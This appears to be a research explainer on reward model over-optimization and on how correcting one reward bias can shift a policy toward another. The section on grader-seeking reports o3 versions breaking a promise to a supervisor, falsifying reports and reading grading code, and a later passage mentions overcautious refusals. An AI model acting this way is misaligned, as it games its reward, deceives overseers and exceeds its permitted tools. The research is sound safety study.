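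If 1% of the examples in an NLI test set contain a shortcut, a classifier that gets all of them wrong loses one point of accuracy. A shortcut that is equally rare can lower a reward model's accuracy by about as much. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses contain a certain reassuring phrase unrelated to their quality, and that the reward model always ranks a response with the phrase above one without it but ranks all other pairs correctly. Exactly one response has the phrase in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, of random pairs. The reward model gets about half of those wrong, so its accuracy is still about 99%.

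If this reward model is used for best-of-64 selection, the chance that none of the 64 responses contains the phrase is 0.99^64, or 53%. In the other 47% of cases, it selects a response with the phrase, which is usually of about average quality because there are only one or two to choose from. If quality is normally distributed, best-of-64 loses about 44% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give.

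The table repeats the calculation for rarer phrases and other values of N.

| Responses with the phrase | Accuracy lost | Chosen by best-of-16 | Chosen by best-of-64 | Chosen by best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 15% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.2% | 0.6% | 10% |

A phrase that appears in 0.1% of responses would cause about two errors in a test set of 2,000 pairs, but best-of-1,024 would select a response containing it most of the time. The direction of the error matters too. If the reward model always ranked responses with the 1% phrase last instead of first, its accuracy would also be 99%, but best-of-64 would lose almost nothing, since it could still choose from about 63 other responses.

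*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar shift during the training of a legal reasoning model. The researchers designed the proxy reward to favor surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. Citations and jargon were nearly absent from the model's answers before training, so a test set of those answers would have contained few cases that exposed the flaw. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment shows how far a policy can move, but not how often learned reward models have flaws like this.

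### What does a low test error guarantee?

A classifier with low error on enough training data will probably have low error on test data from the same distribution. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask what low error implies for a reward model once a policy has optimized it. They measure the policy's failure by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. The reward model's error is the average gap between its scores and the true reward, as a share of the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with error below a limit ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

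Their first result is positive. If the data distribution gives every possible response some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. Lukas Fluri explains in a summary of the paper how small that has to be. For a single prompt, the condition reduces to

ε < L × (probability of the rarest response) / √2

If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and a developer accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. Most possible responses to a chat prompt are far rarer than one in a million, and the condition can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2.

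The negative result assumes a fixed ε and a bad policy that writes only responses whose total probability in the training data is below ε. A reward model could score every other response correctly but give the bad policy's responses the highest scores. Its average error would still be below ε, but the bad policy would be optimal under it. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary text but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space, so a reward model can overrate answers in that style with little effect on its test error.

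Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose responses don't overlap, no data distribution can cover all of them well enough to be safe. If ε is 1%, a hundred harmful answer styles would be enough.

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models trained on comparisons of the reference policy's responses, even when policy training includes a KL penalty. It applies if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. The penalty doesn't prevent the problem, because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose β is 0.05 and all responses have the same score except one, which the reference policy writes once in a million times. That response needs to score only 0.05 × log(1,000,000), or 0.69 points, higher than the others for the ideal policy to write it half the time.

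These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. The theorems show that low test error alone doesn't guarantee a good policy, but we need experiments to measure how much quality a policy loses in practice.

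### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first extensive measurements of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. The gold score rose at first but later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is the pattern they call over-optimization.

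Two formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score to zero at the start:

best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger b means that the gold score peaks earlier. With best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for 64 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

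Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. Average error can therefore be informative when reward models differ only in size and data. Debiasing also changes which errors remain, which may be why accuracy was a poor guide in the length experiments.

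Independent, normally distributed noise wouldn't explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then stronger selection always improves quality, by half as much as it raises the proxy score. As Gao and colleagues note, the decline means either that the noise has a different distribution or that some other problem is present. A systematic preference for longer responses would be one such problem.

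### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may use. The greatest possible gain in quality is then roughly proportional to

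√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simple model in which each response's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model is. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of 2M draws averages at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so the policy can't gain by choosing them.

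Under this formula, the useful amount of optimization grows very slowly with the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports twice the KL divergence but increases the possible gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N selection gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while one based on √M explained 80.3%. But a curve based on log M explained almost as much as the √(log M) curve (99.0%), and slightly more when the labels were noisy (95.4% against 95.1%). The experiments therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

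The formula also describes a best case. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't do. They selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already written, and didn't train a policy. Their theory predicts that the gain levels off, not that quality falls, because its ideal reward model gives each response its expected quality. A response that the data give no information about therefore gets an average score. A real reward model can give such a response a very high score, as in the examples of Fluri and colleagues.

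### How much do the KL penalty and limited sampling protect?

Ordinary training may stay far from the worst case. Best-of-16 can select only from its 16 draws, and a KL penalty discourages responses that the reference policy would rarely write.

Kwa and colleagues give some support to this objection. They prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the reward model's error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper bound. They also searched for token sequences that Starling 7B, an open reward model, scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was extremely improbable under the reference policy. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. It could gain far more from ordinary high-scoring responses at the same divergence.

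The KL penalty protects much less against common flaws than against rare ones. Take a policy that always uses the reassuring phrase from the earlier example but otherwise writes like the reference policy. If 1% of reference responses contain the phrase, the policy's KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6. If only 0.01% contain it, the divergence is 9.2. The divergence would be about 1,340 for a policy that always wrote the token sequence found by Kwa and colleagues. A penalty that effectively rules out that sequence may still allow the phrase in either case.

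Limited sampling protects against the rarer phrase, which best-of-64 would select less than 1% of the time. But reinforcement learning draws many more samples. A run with 500,000 responses would produce the rarer phrase about 50 times even if the policy never changed, and each high score makes the phrase more likely in later responses.

Kwa and colleagues also doubt that a reward model's errors are independent of quality in practice. Length bias is a counterexample, because length and quality tend to rise together. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The objection is right that moderate optimization usually helps, since gold scores rose before they fell. But a KL penalty mainly limits how far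 the policy moves, and a small move toward a common flaw can do a lot of harm.

### Over-optimization without a search

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model to score the policy's new responses. DPO should therefore avoid over-optimization if over-optimization required a search for high scores.

A policy's search doesn't differ from a fixed distribution shift. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, and the formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a loose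 KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of the training data. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline. For DPO, the accuracy of the model's implicit rewards had little or no relation to its win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that the data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two the same probability, judges who compare them are evenly split, and nobody judges the third. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two responses equal probability. They could have 50% each, or 1% each with 98% left for the third. In small simulations, DPO and the related methods moved probability to responses outside the data.

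An NLI classifier only chooses among three labels for a pair of sentences that someone else wrote, whereas a DPO policy writes its own responses. Training can shift the policy towards responses that nobody has compared. Over-optimization can therefore happen without a separate search, but the responses still depend on the model's own errors.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that guarantees for ordinary DPO require data that cover every policy it could produce, including the bad ones. Without such data, DPO may do much worse than a good policy that the data cover well. They instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses to which all of these policies give a high probability. For a finite set of prompts and responses, they prove that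 it's then enough for the data to cover the good policy one hopes to match.

### Classifiers whose inputs respond to them

Some classifiers also face inputs that change in response to their decisions. When a filter blocks a spammer's messages, the spammer rewrites them, so a filter that works well on last year's spam may miss this year's. Researchers call this problem strategic classification, because people change their features to get a better decision.

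*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats strategic classification as a special case of a broader problem, in which a model's predictions affect the data it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then shifts the distribution.

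The important distinction is between fixed inputs and inputs that respond to the model's scores, rather than between classifiers and reward models. NLI test sets are fixed, and so are a reward model's inputs if it only compares finished answers from two chatbots and nobody uses its scores to train or select responses. Its inputs become responsive once someone optimizes against it.

A natural remedy is to keep retraining the model on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl with a single lowest point) and a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The last condition is hard to meet in policy training, since a flaw that affects 1% of reference responses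 can determine nearly half of the responses that best-of-64 selects. A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one. A reward model could score its own policy's responses accurately even though a different reward model would have produced a better policy.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model and optimized a policy against it. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, and the results were best when each reward model was trained on data from all rounds so far. But the gains became small after three rounds for most versions of the method, and some over-optimization remained after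 four rounds in all of them. McCoy and colleagues needed to add HANS-like training pairs only once because the test pairs stayed the same, whereas a policy can respond to a corrected reward model by moving to another feature.

### What if the policy anticipates its grader?

A policy doesn't need to know anything about its reward model to find high-scoring responses, whereas spammers know that filters exist and try to guess their rules. The policy produces responses, some of them happen to score highly, and training makes those more likely. Work from July 2026 suggests that training can also teach a model to aim at whatever it believes its grader rewards.

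*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader usually rewards what developers want, so a model's behavior doesn't show which of the two it follows. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents. One set says, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another set says the reverse. If each copy tends to use the marks its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

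Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and weaker or uncertain on others. The model's choices changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the shift toward the grader, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for it.

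Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

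A tendency like this would make a flaw's rarity less of a protection. In the best-of-64 example, the reward model can select the reassuring phrase only if the reference policy happens to write it. A policy that correctly guesses that its grader rewards the phrase could start using it at once, even if it had almost never done so before. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage such guessing, because it earns high rewards in many environments. *Physics of RL* makes a related prediction from a toy model, in which reasoning about the reward can start out very rare and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training.

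These experiments don't show that a policy can work out a reward model's unknown bias by itself, because the documents described what the grader rewarded. That grader was also an automatic code grader, not a model trained on preferences. In tests designed to reveal whether models look for information about their graders, some versions of o3 searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples. A policy can't find a learned reward model's biases by reading such code, but it might learn about common ones, such as a preference for length, from published research. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned from documents what reward models score highly, and then behaved accordingly.

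## Where does the pressure go when one bias is removed?

When a reward model overvalues both length and a confident tone, correcting only the length bias may lead the policy to produce more confident responses instead of longer ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues define the possible outcomes by comparing two ideal policies with the same reference policy and KL penalty. One optimizes the original reward model and the other optimizes the corrected model. They ask whether the two policies differ in true reward, and whether they differ in the average of any spurious feature other than the one that was corrected. A feature is spurious here if it makes no difference to the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known.

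| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | None changes |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | None changes |
| No effect | Stays the same | None changes |

These outcomes depend on what the policies write, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that the first four can't be distinguished using scores on a fixed audit distribution. The same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one reference policy and fail with another. The outcome can also depend on which responses a researcher used to fit the correction.

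The paper's definition of substitution is broader than the ordinary meaning because it counts either an increase or a decrease in another spurious feature. In one of its numerical examples of harmful substitution, the corrected feature and a second spurious feature tend to rise together. Removing the first bias makes the policy exploit the second feature less, and the true reward falls only because the corrected feature was correlated with quality. Most people would call that overcorrection. Identifying substitution in the ordinary sense also requires checking that the second feature increased.

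### An example with length and confidence

Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed across the reference policy's responses to a prompt, each with variance 1. Their correlation is −0.6, because responses that hedge tend to be longer. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.8 points per unit of confidence, and the KL coefficient β is 1.

The earlier formula for the change in average length extends to several features. For each feature, multiply its covariance with every rewarded feature by that feature's slope, add the results and divide by β:

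change in length = 1 × 1 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0.52

change in confidence = (−0.6) × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.20

Now remove the length slope and leave everything else alone:

change in length = (−0.6) × 0.8 = −0.48

change in confidence = 1 × 0.8 = 0.80

The policy's responses are now shorter than the reference policy's, and the increase in confidence is four times as large as before, although the reward for confidence has not changed. The reward for length had limited the increase in confidence, because favoring long responses also favored hedged ones. The correction removed that limit rather than moving pressure from length to confidence.

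The table shows the effect of other corrections.

| Remaining length slope | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | +0.52 | +0.20 |
| 0.48 | 0 | +0.51 |
| 0 | −0.48 | +0.80 |
| −1 (a penalty on length) | −1.48 | +1.40 |

The second row shows the result of subtracting length until it no longer correlates with the score. This milder correction keeps the average length at its starting value, but confidence still rises by more than twice its original increase. Each further point taken off the length slope adds 0.6 to confidence, so an excessive penalty makes the problem worse.

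The effect of removing the length slope depends on the sign of the correlation. If the correlation were +0.6, removing the slope would reduce both biases. The policy's increase in length would fall from 1.48 to 0.48, and its increase in confidence would fall from 1.40 to 0.80.

It also helps to compare the new policy with the reference policy, not only with the uncorrected one. If the reward model didn't value confidence at all, the uncorrected policy would be 0.6 less confident than the reference policy. Removing the length slope would then raise confidence only back to the reference level, so the policy wouldn't be exploiting anything.

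Whether substitution is harmful depends on a third feature, quality. Suppose quality is unrelated to confidence but has a correlation of 0.3 with length. Removing the length slope then lowers average quality by 0.3. If the correlation is −0.3, average quality rises by 0.3, and the debiasing succeeds with higher confidence as a side effect. Confidence rises by the same amount in both cases but doesn't cause the change in quality, because a spurious feature by definition can't affect the true reward directly. This consequence is awkward, since people usually worry about overconfidence because they think it makes answers worse.

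### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, against an open Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

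They then asked each policy 1,000 free-response trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4-point penalty | 8-point penalty |
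|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers given up | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the 8-point penalty, responses were shorter, stated confidence was higher and TriviaQA accuracy was much lower than without a penalty. These three differences were statistically significant, but the differences in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy were not. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence nearly unchanged, so the penalty rather than reinforcement learning itself caused the damage.

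Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence taking the place of length. The results fit that description only loosely, because most of the change was in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, with 15 points of the increase coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence.

Training towards short responses may instead have reduced accuracy by making the model worse at recalling facts or more inclined to refuse. The researchers consider more refusals unlikely but didn't measure them. They also cite experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which policies trained with a similar length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. An increase in refusals would also be substitution, but onto a different feature.

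The study also did not test whether confident wording earned the new policy higher scores. It measured confidence on trivia questions, while training used general prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A direct test would take responses of equal length from the new policy and compare the reward model's scores for the more and less confident ones.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed values instead of estimating how much this reward model overvalued length, and in a separate test its scores correlated with length at only 0.13 among responses to the same prompt. Ordinary training lengthened responses by just 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit left them little room to grow. The 4-point penalty was enough to bring the average back to about its starting length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence it produced could have been noise. Clear harm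 appeared when the penalty pushed responses well below their starting length. An exact correction does the same in the two-feature example, so the drop in length doesn't prove that the penalty was excessive. But a correction fitted to the reward model might have been gentler.

The researchers trained one small policy on one set of prompts, with one reward model that they never retrained. With only four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strong penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious damage that a multiple-choice test misses. It is weaker evidence that the damage came from a shift towards confidence, and it provides little evidence of how often debiased reward models cause the same problem.

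### Which biases are linked?

Substitution in the ordinary sense requires a second feature that the reward model overvalues and that tends to rise when the first one falls. There is good evidence that reward models overvalue confidence. Fein and colleagues tested five of them, including the Skywork model from the GRPO experiment, on questions with known answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it had this hedge.

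Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which language models hedged, qualified and elaborated more when their confidence was low, which made their responses longer. A length penalty therefore discourages the same hedges that the reward model already scores low.

An analysis of sycophancy used 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault, and an AI judge had labeled whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior anyway. Among responses to the same post, and after adjusting for differences between models, the endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). One plausible reason is that explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words.

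The link between sycophancy and response length depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models also gave separate verdicts on whether the poster was at fault, and clearing the poster in those verdicts had no reliable association with the length of the open-ended response. The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of responses. Endorsing responses were shorter on average in only six of the eight models.

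If shorter responses are more sycophantic, a length penalty should increase sycophancy, but the GRPO experiment showed no clear increase. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model already gave up correct answers so often that the rate had little room to rise. This isn't very convincing, because the rate was only 65%. A better explanation may be that endorsing someone's behavior and abandoning a correct answer are different kinds of sycophancy, and only the first has a known link to response length.

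Other work points to a link in the opposite direction. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also showed more of the other. In that setting, correcting length might reduce sycophancy. To predict what a correction will do, a developer therefore needs to know both the biases and how the features vary together in the particular policy's responses.

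Some reward model biases don't depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues describe how Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the same Skywork model by rewriting responses without changing their length. Of the 17 attributes tested, the reward model favored 10 that a stronger AI judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Because the rewrites matched the originals in length, a correction based on length alone would leave these preferences intact. The auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit every such bias.

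### The same problem in classifiers

Researchers had already seen that correcting for one shortcut in supervised learning can make another more harmful. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unidentified ones. The NLI results of Liu, Zheng and colleagues fit this pattern, since training against word overlap improved accuracy on HANS but lowered it on a test of hypothesis-only cues.

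The best-known example comes from image classification. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) used pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object usually indicated the correct label. Methods that reduced classifiers' reliance on one of these shortcuts made them do worse when the other was misleading. However, Lamparth and colleagues note that accuracy fell less than before on pictures where neither shortcut helped.

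*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how both results can be true. In its model, a linear classifier adds up the evidence from the real object and from each shortcut. Suppose the car contributes 1 point towards the correct label. The background contributes 1.5 points if it fits the label and −1.5 if it doesn't, and the second object contributes 1.2 or −1.2 in the same way. A total above zero gives the correct label.

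| Picture | Original total | Total without the second-object shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Only the second object misleads | −1.2 + 2.5 = 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Both mislead | −1.7 | −0.5 |

The classifier got the first picture right only because the second object compensated for the misleading background, so removing the second shortcut makes it get that picture wrong. The weight on the background is still 1.5, so the classifier doesn't rely on it more than before, but it has lost what Alavi calls "accidental support". In the two-feature example, the reward for length provided the same kind of support by holding confidence down.

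Alavi proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of pictures, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Removing only some of the shortcuts can be enough, because once the evidence from the real object outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, every picture in which that evidence is intact gets the right label. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy, and neural networks trained on images showed the same pattern. The proof assumes that the shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known, which length and confidence in the earlier example are not.

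### What does the policy add?

Removing a bias from a classifier can make it misclassify pictures that the bias had accidentally helped it get right, but those pictures don't become more common. Training a policy does make the responses that its reward model overrates more common. In the two-feature example, call a response very confident if its confidence is at least one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. About 16% of the reference policy's responses are very confident, compared with 21% after training on the original reward model and 42% after training on the corrected one.

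A small leftover bias changes a classifier's label only in close cases, whereas it always shifts the ideal policy's responses. Removing the largest biases until the real signal outweighs the rest is therefore enough for Alavi's classifier, but a policy can still exploit the remaining biases.

Finally, the worst-group guarantee covers a fixed list of groups, defined by which shortcuts mislead in each. A policy can write responses that were too rare to be included in any such list, like those with the cat emoji in Fluri's example. A developer who finds a new bias in those responses can correct it and retrain, but the correction may again remove something that was offsetting another bias.

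## What would show that a reward model has been debiased?

NLI researchers could check a debiased classifier on HANS, a test set designed so that the shortcut fails. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an equivalent test for a reward model, a fixed set of responses on which length or confidence misleads, cannot by itself establish that a correction worked, because the outcome also depends on the policy. Measurements on the responses of optimized policies can settle the question in principle, but few researchers have made all the necessary ones.

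### Four developers with the same test results

Fluri and colleagues had shown that a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. The new proof extends this to every score computed on a fixed audit distribution, such as ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy on pairs matched for style, or the correlation between reward and length. It holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the audit.

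One example is enough for the proof. Suppose each response has a length, a confidence and a quality, and the true reward is quality alone. The reward model adds the three with equal weight. A correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1.

Four developers apply this correction to this reward model, each with a different reference policy. The policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality. If β is 1, removing length from the reward changes average confidence and average quality each by minus that feature's correlation with length.

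| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four developers get identical audit results, because they audit the same responses with the same scores and the same true rewards. No number computed from the audit can distinguish the developer whose policy improved from the one whose policy got worse. A larger audit set or a longer list of features wouldn't help, since the missing information is about the reference policy. (The published proof has a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5, so confidence falls in its substitution case. With the sign changed, the proof also covers substitution in the ordinary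 sense, where the policy exploits confidence more.)

The example assumes that the audit responses don't come from the reference policy, which is normal for public benchmarks because they collect responses from many models. A developer who audits responses from their own reference policy, and knows β, can weight each one by e^(r/β) to approximate the optimized policy. But this works only for light optimization. If the scores are normally distributed, 10,000 weighted responses give about as much information as 1,350 unweighted ones when the optimized policy has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy, and about as much as a single response when the divergence is 4.5.

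The theorem shows only that the four cases are possible, not that they are equally common, so audit scores could still predict the outcome most of the time. Lamparth and colleagues used normal distributions and linear rewards to make the calculation easy, but they also worked through a version in which the reward contains the square of a feature. Simulated reward models fitted to 100,000 comparisons produced the predicted outcome every time.

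### What the policies' responses add

According to a second theorem, researchers can always identify which of the four outcomes the correction produced by measuring only how it changes the ideal policy's average true reward and its averages for the other spurious features. The proof is short because these changes define the four outcomes. The theorem doesn't make the changes easier to measure.

It assumes that rewards are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can be changed while the others are held fixed. The last assumption can fail, since a five-word response has no room for twenty exclamation marks. Someone also has to decide which features are spurious. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a policy becomes overconfident on half of its prompts and underconfident on the rest.

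The hardest requirement is measuring the true reward of the new responses. Developers have to estimate it with judges or benchmarks, which can miss the damage, as MMLU did in the length-penalty experiment. This is a practical reason to track features that, by definition, don't affect the true reward, such as confidence, because a rise in confidence may be a sign that quality has fallen somewhere the benchmark doesn't cover.

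### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two length corrections on five reward models. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The second, by Fein and colleagues, projects a length direction out of the reward model's internal representation. The test used 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K. For each prompt, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

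The calibration passed the usual audit because it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length, with all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. The length-adjusted win rates compare the responses chosen with and without the calibration.

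| Reward model | Uncorrected | Calibration | Projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

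After calibration, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, but on GSM8K all five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length within each problem. The average accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because accuracy with the Allen Institute model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

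The projection method did better on average, but it wasn't reliable either. It brought the Allen Institute model's correlation close to zero, but that model then had the worst win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest correlation after calibration, yet its choices improved slightly. Even the within-prompt correlation, which is the right one to look at, didn't predict whether the selected responses would be better.

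These results shouldn't count heavily against the calibration method. Its effects on the win rate were small, ranging from 1.8 points below even to 1.2 above. Lamparth and colleagues used one setting for all five models, as Huang and colleagues had, but didn't tune its strength. In the original paper, training with DPO on calibrated rewards raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. The length-controlled win rate also still depends partly on length. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

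The projection method came out ahead, but some of the same researchers developed it. The re-evaluation also doesn't meet the standard of the researchers' own second theorem, because they didn't measure confidence or any other spurious feature in the selected responses. Where the win rate fell, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution.

### Thirty methods without a certificate

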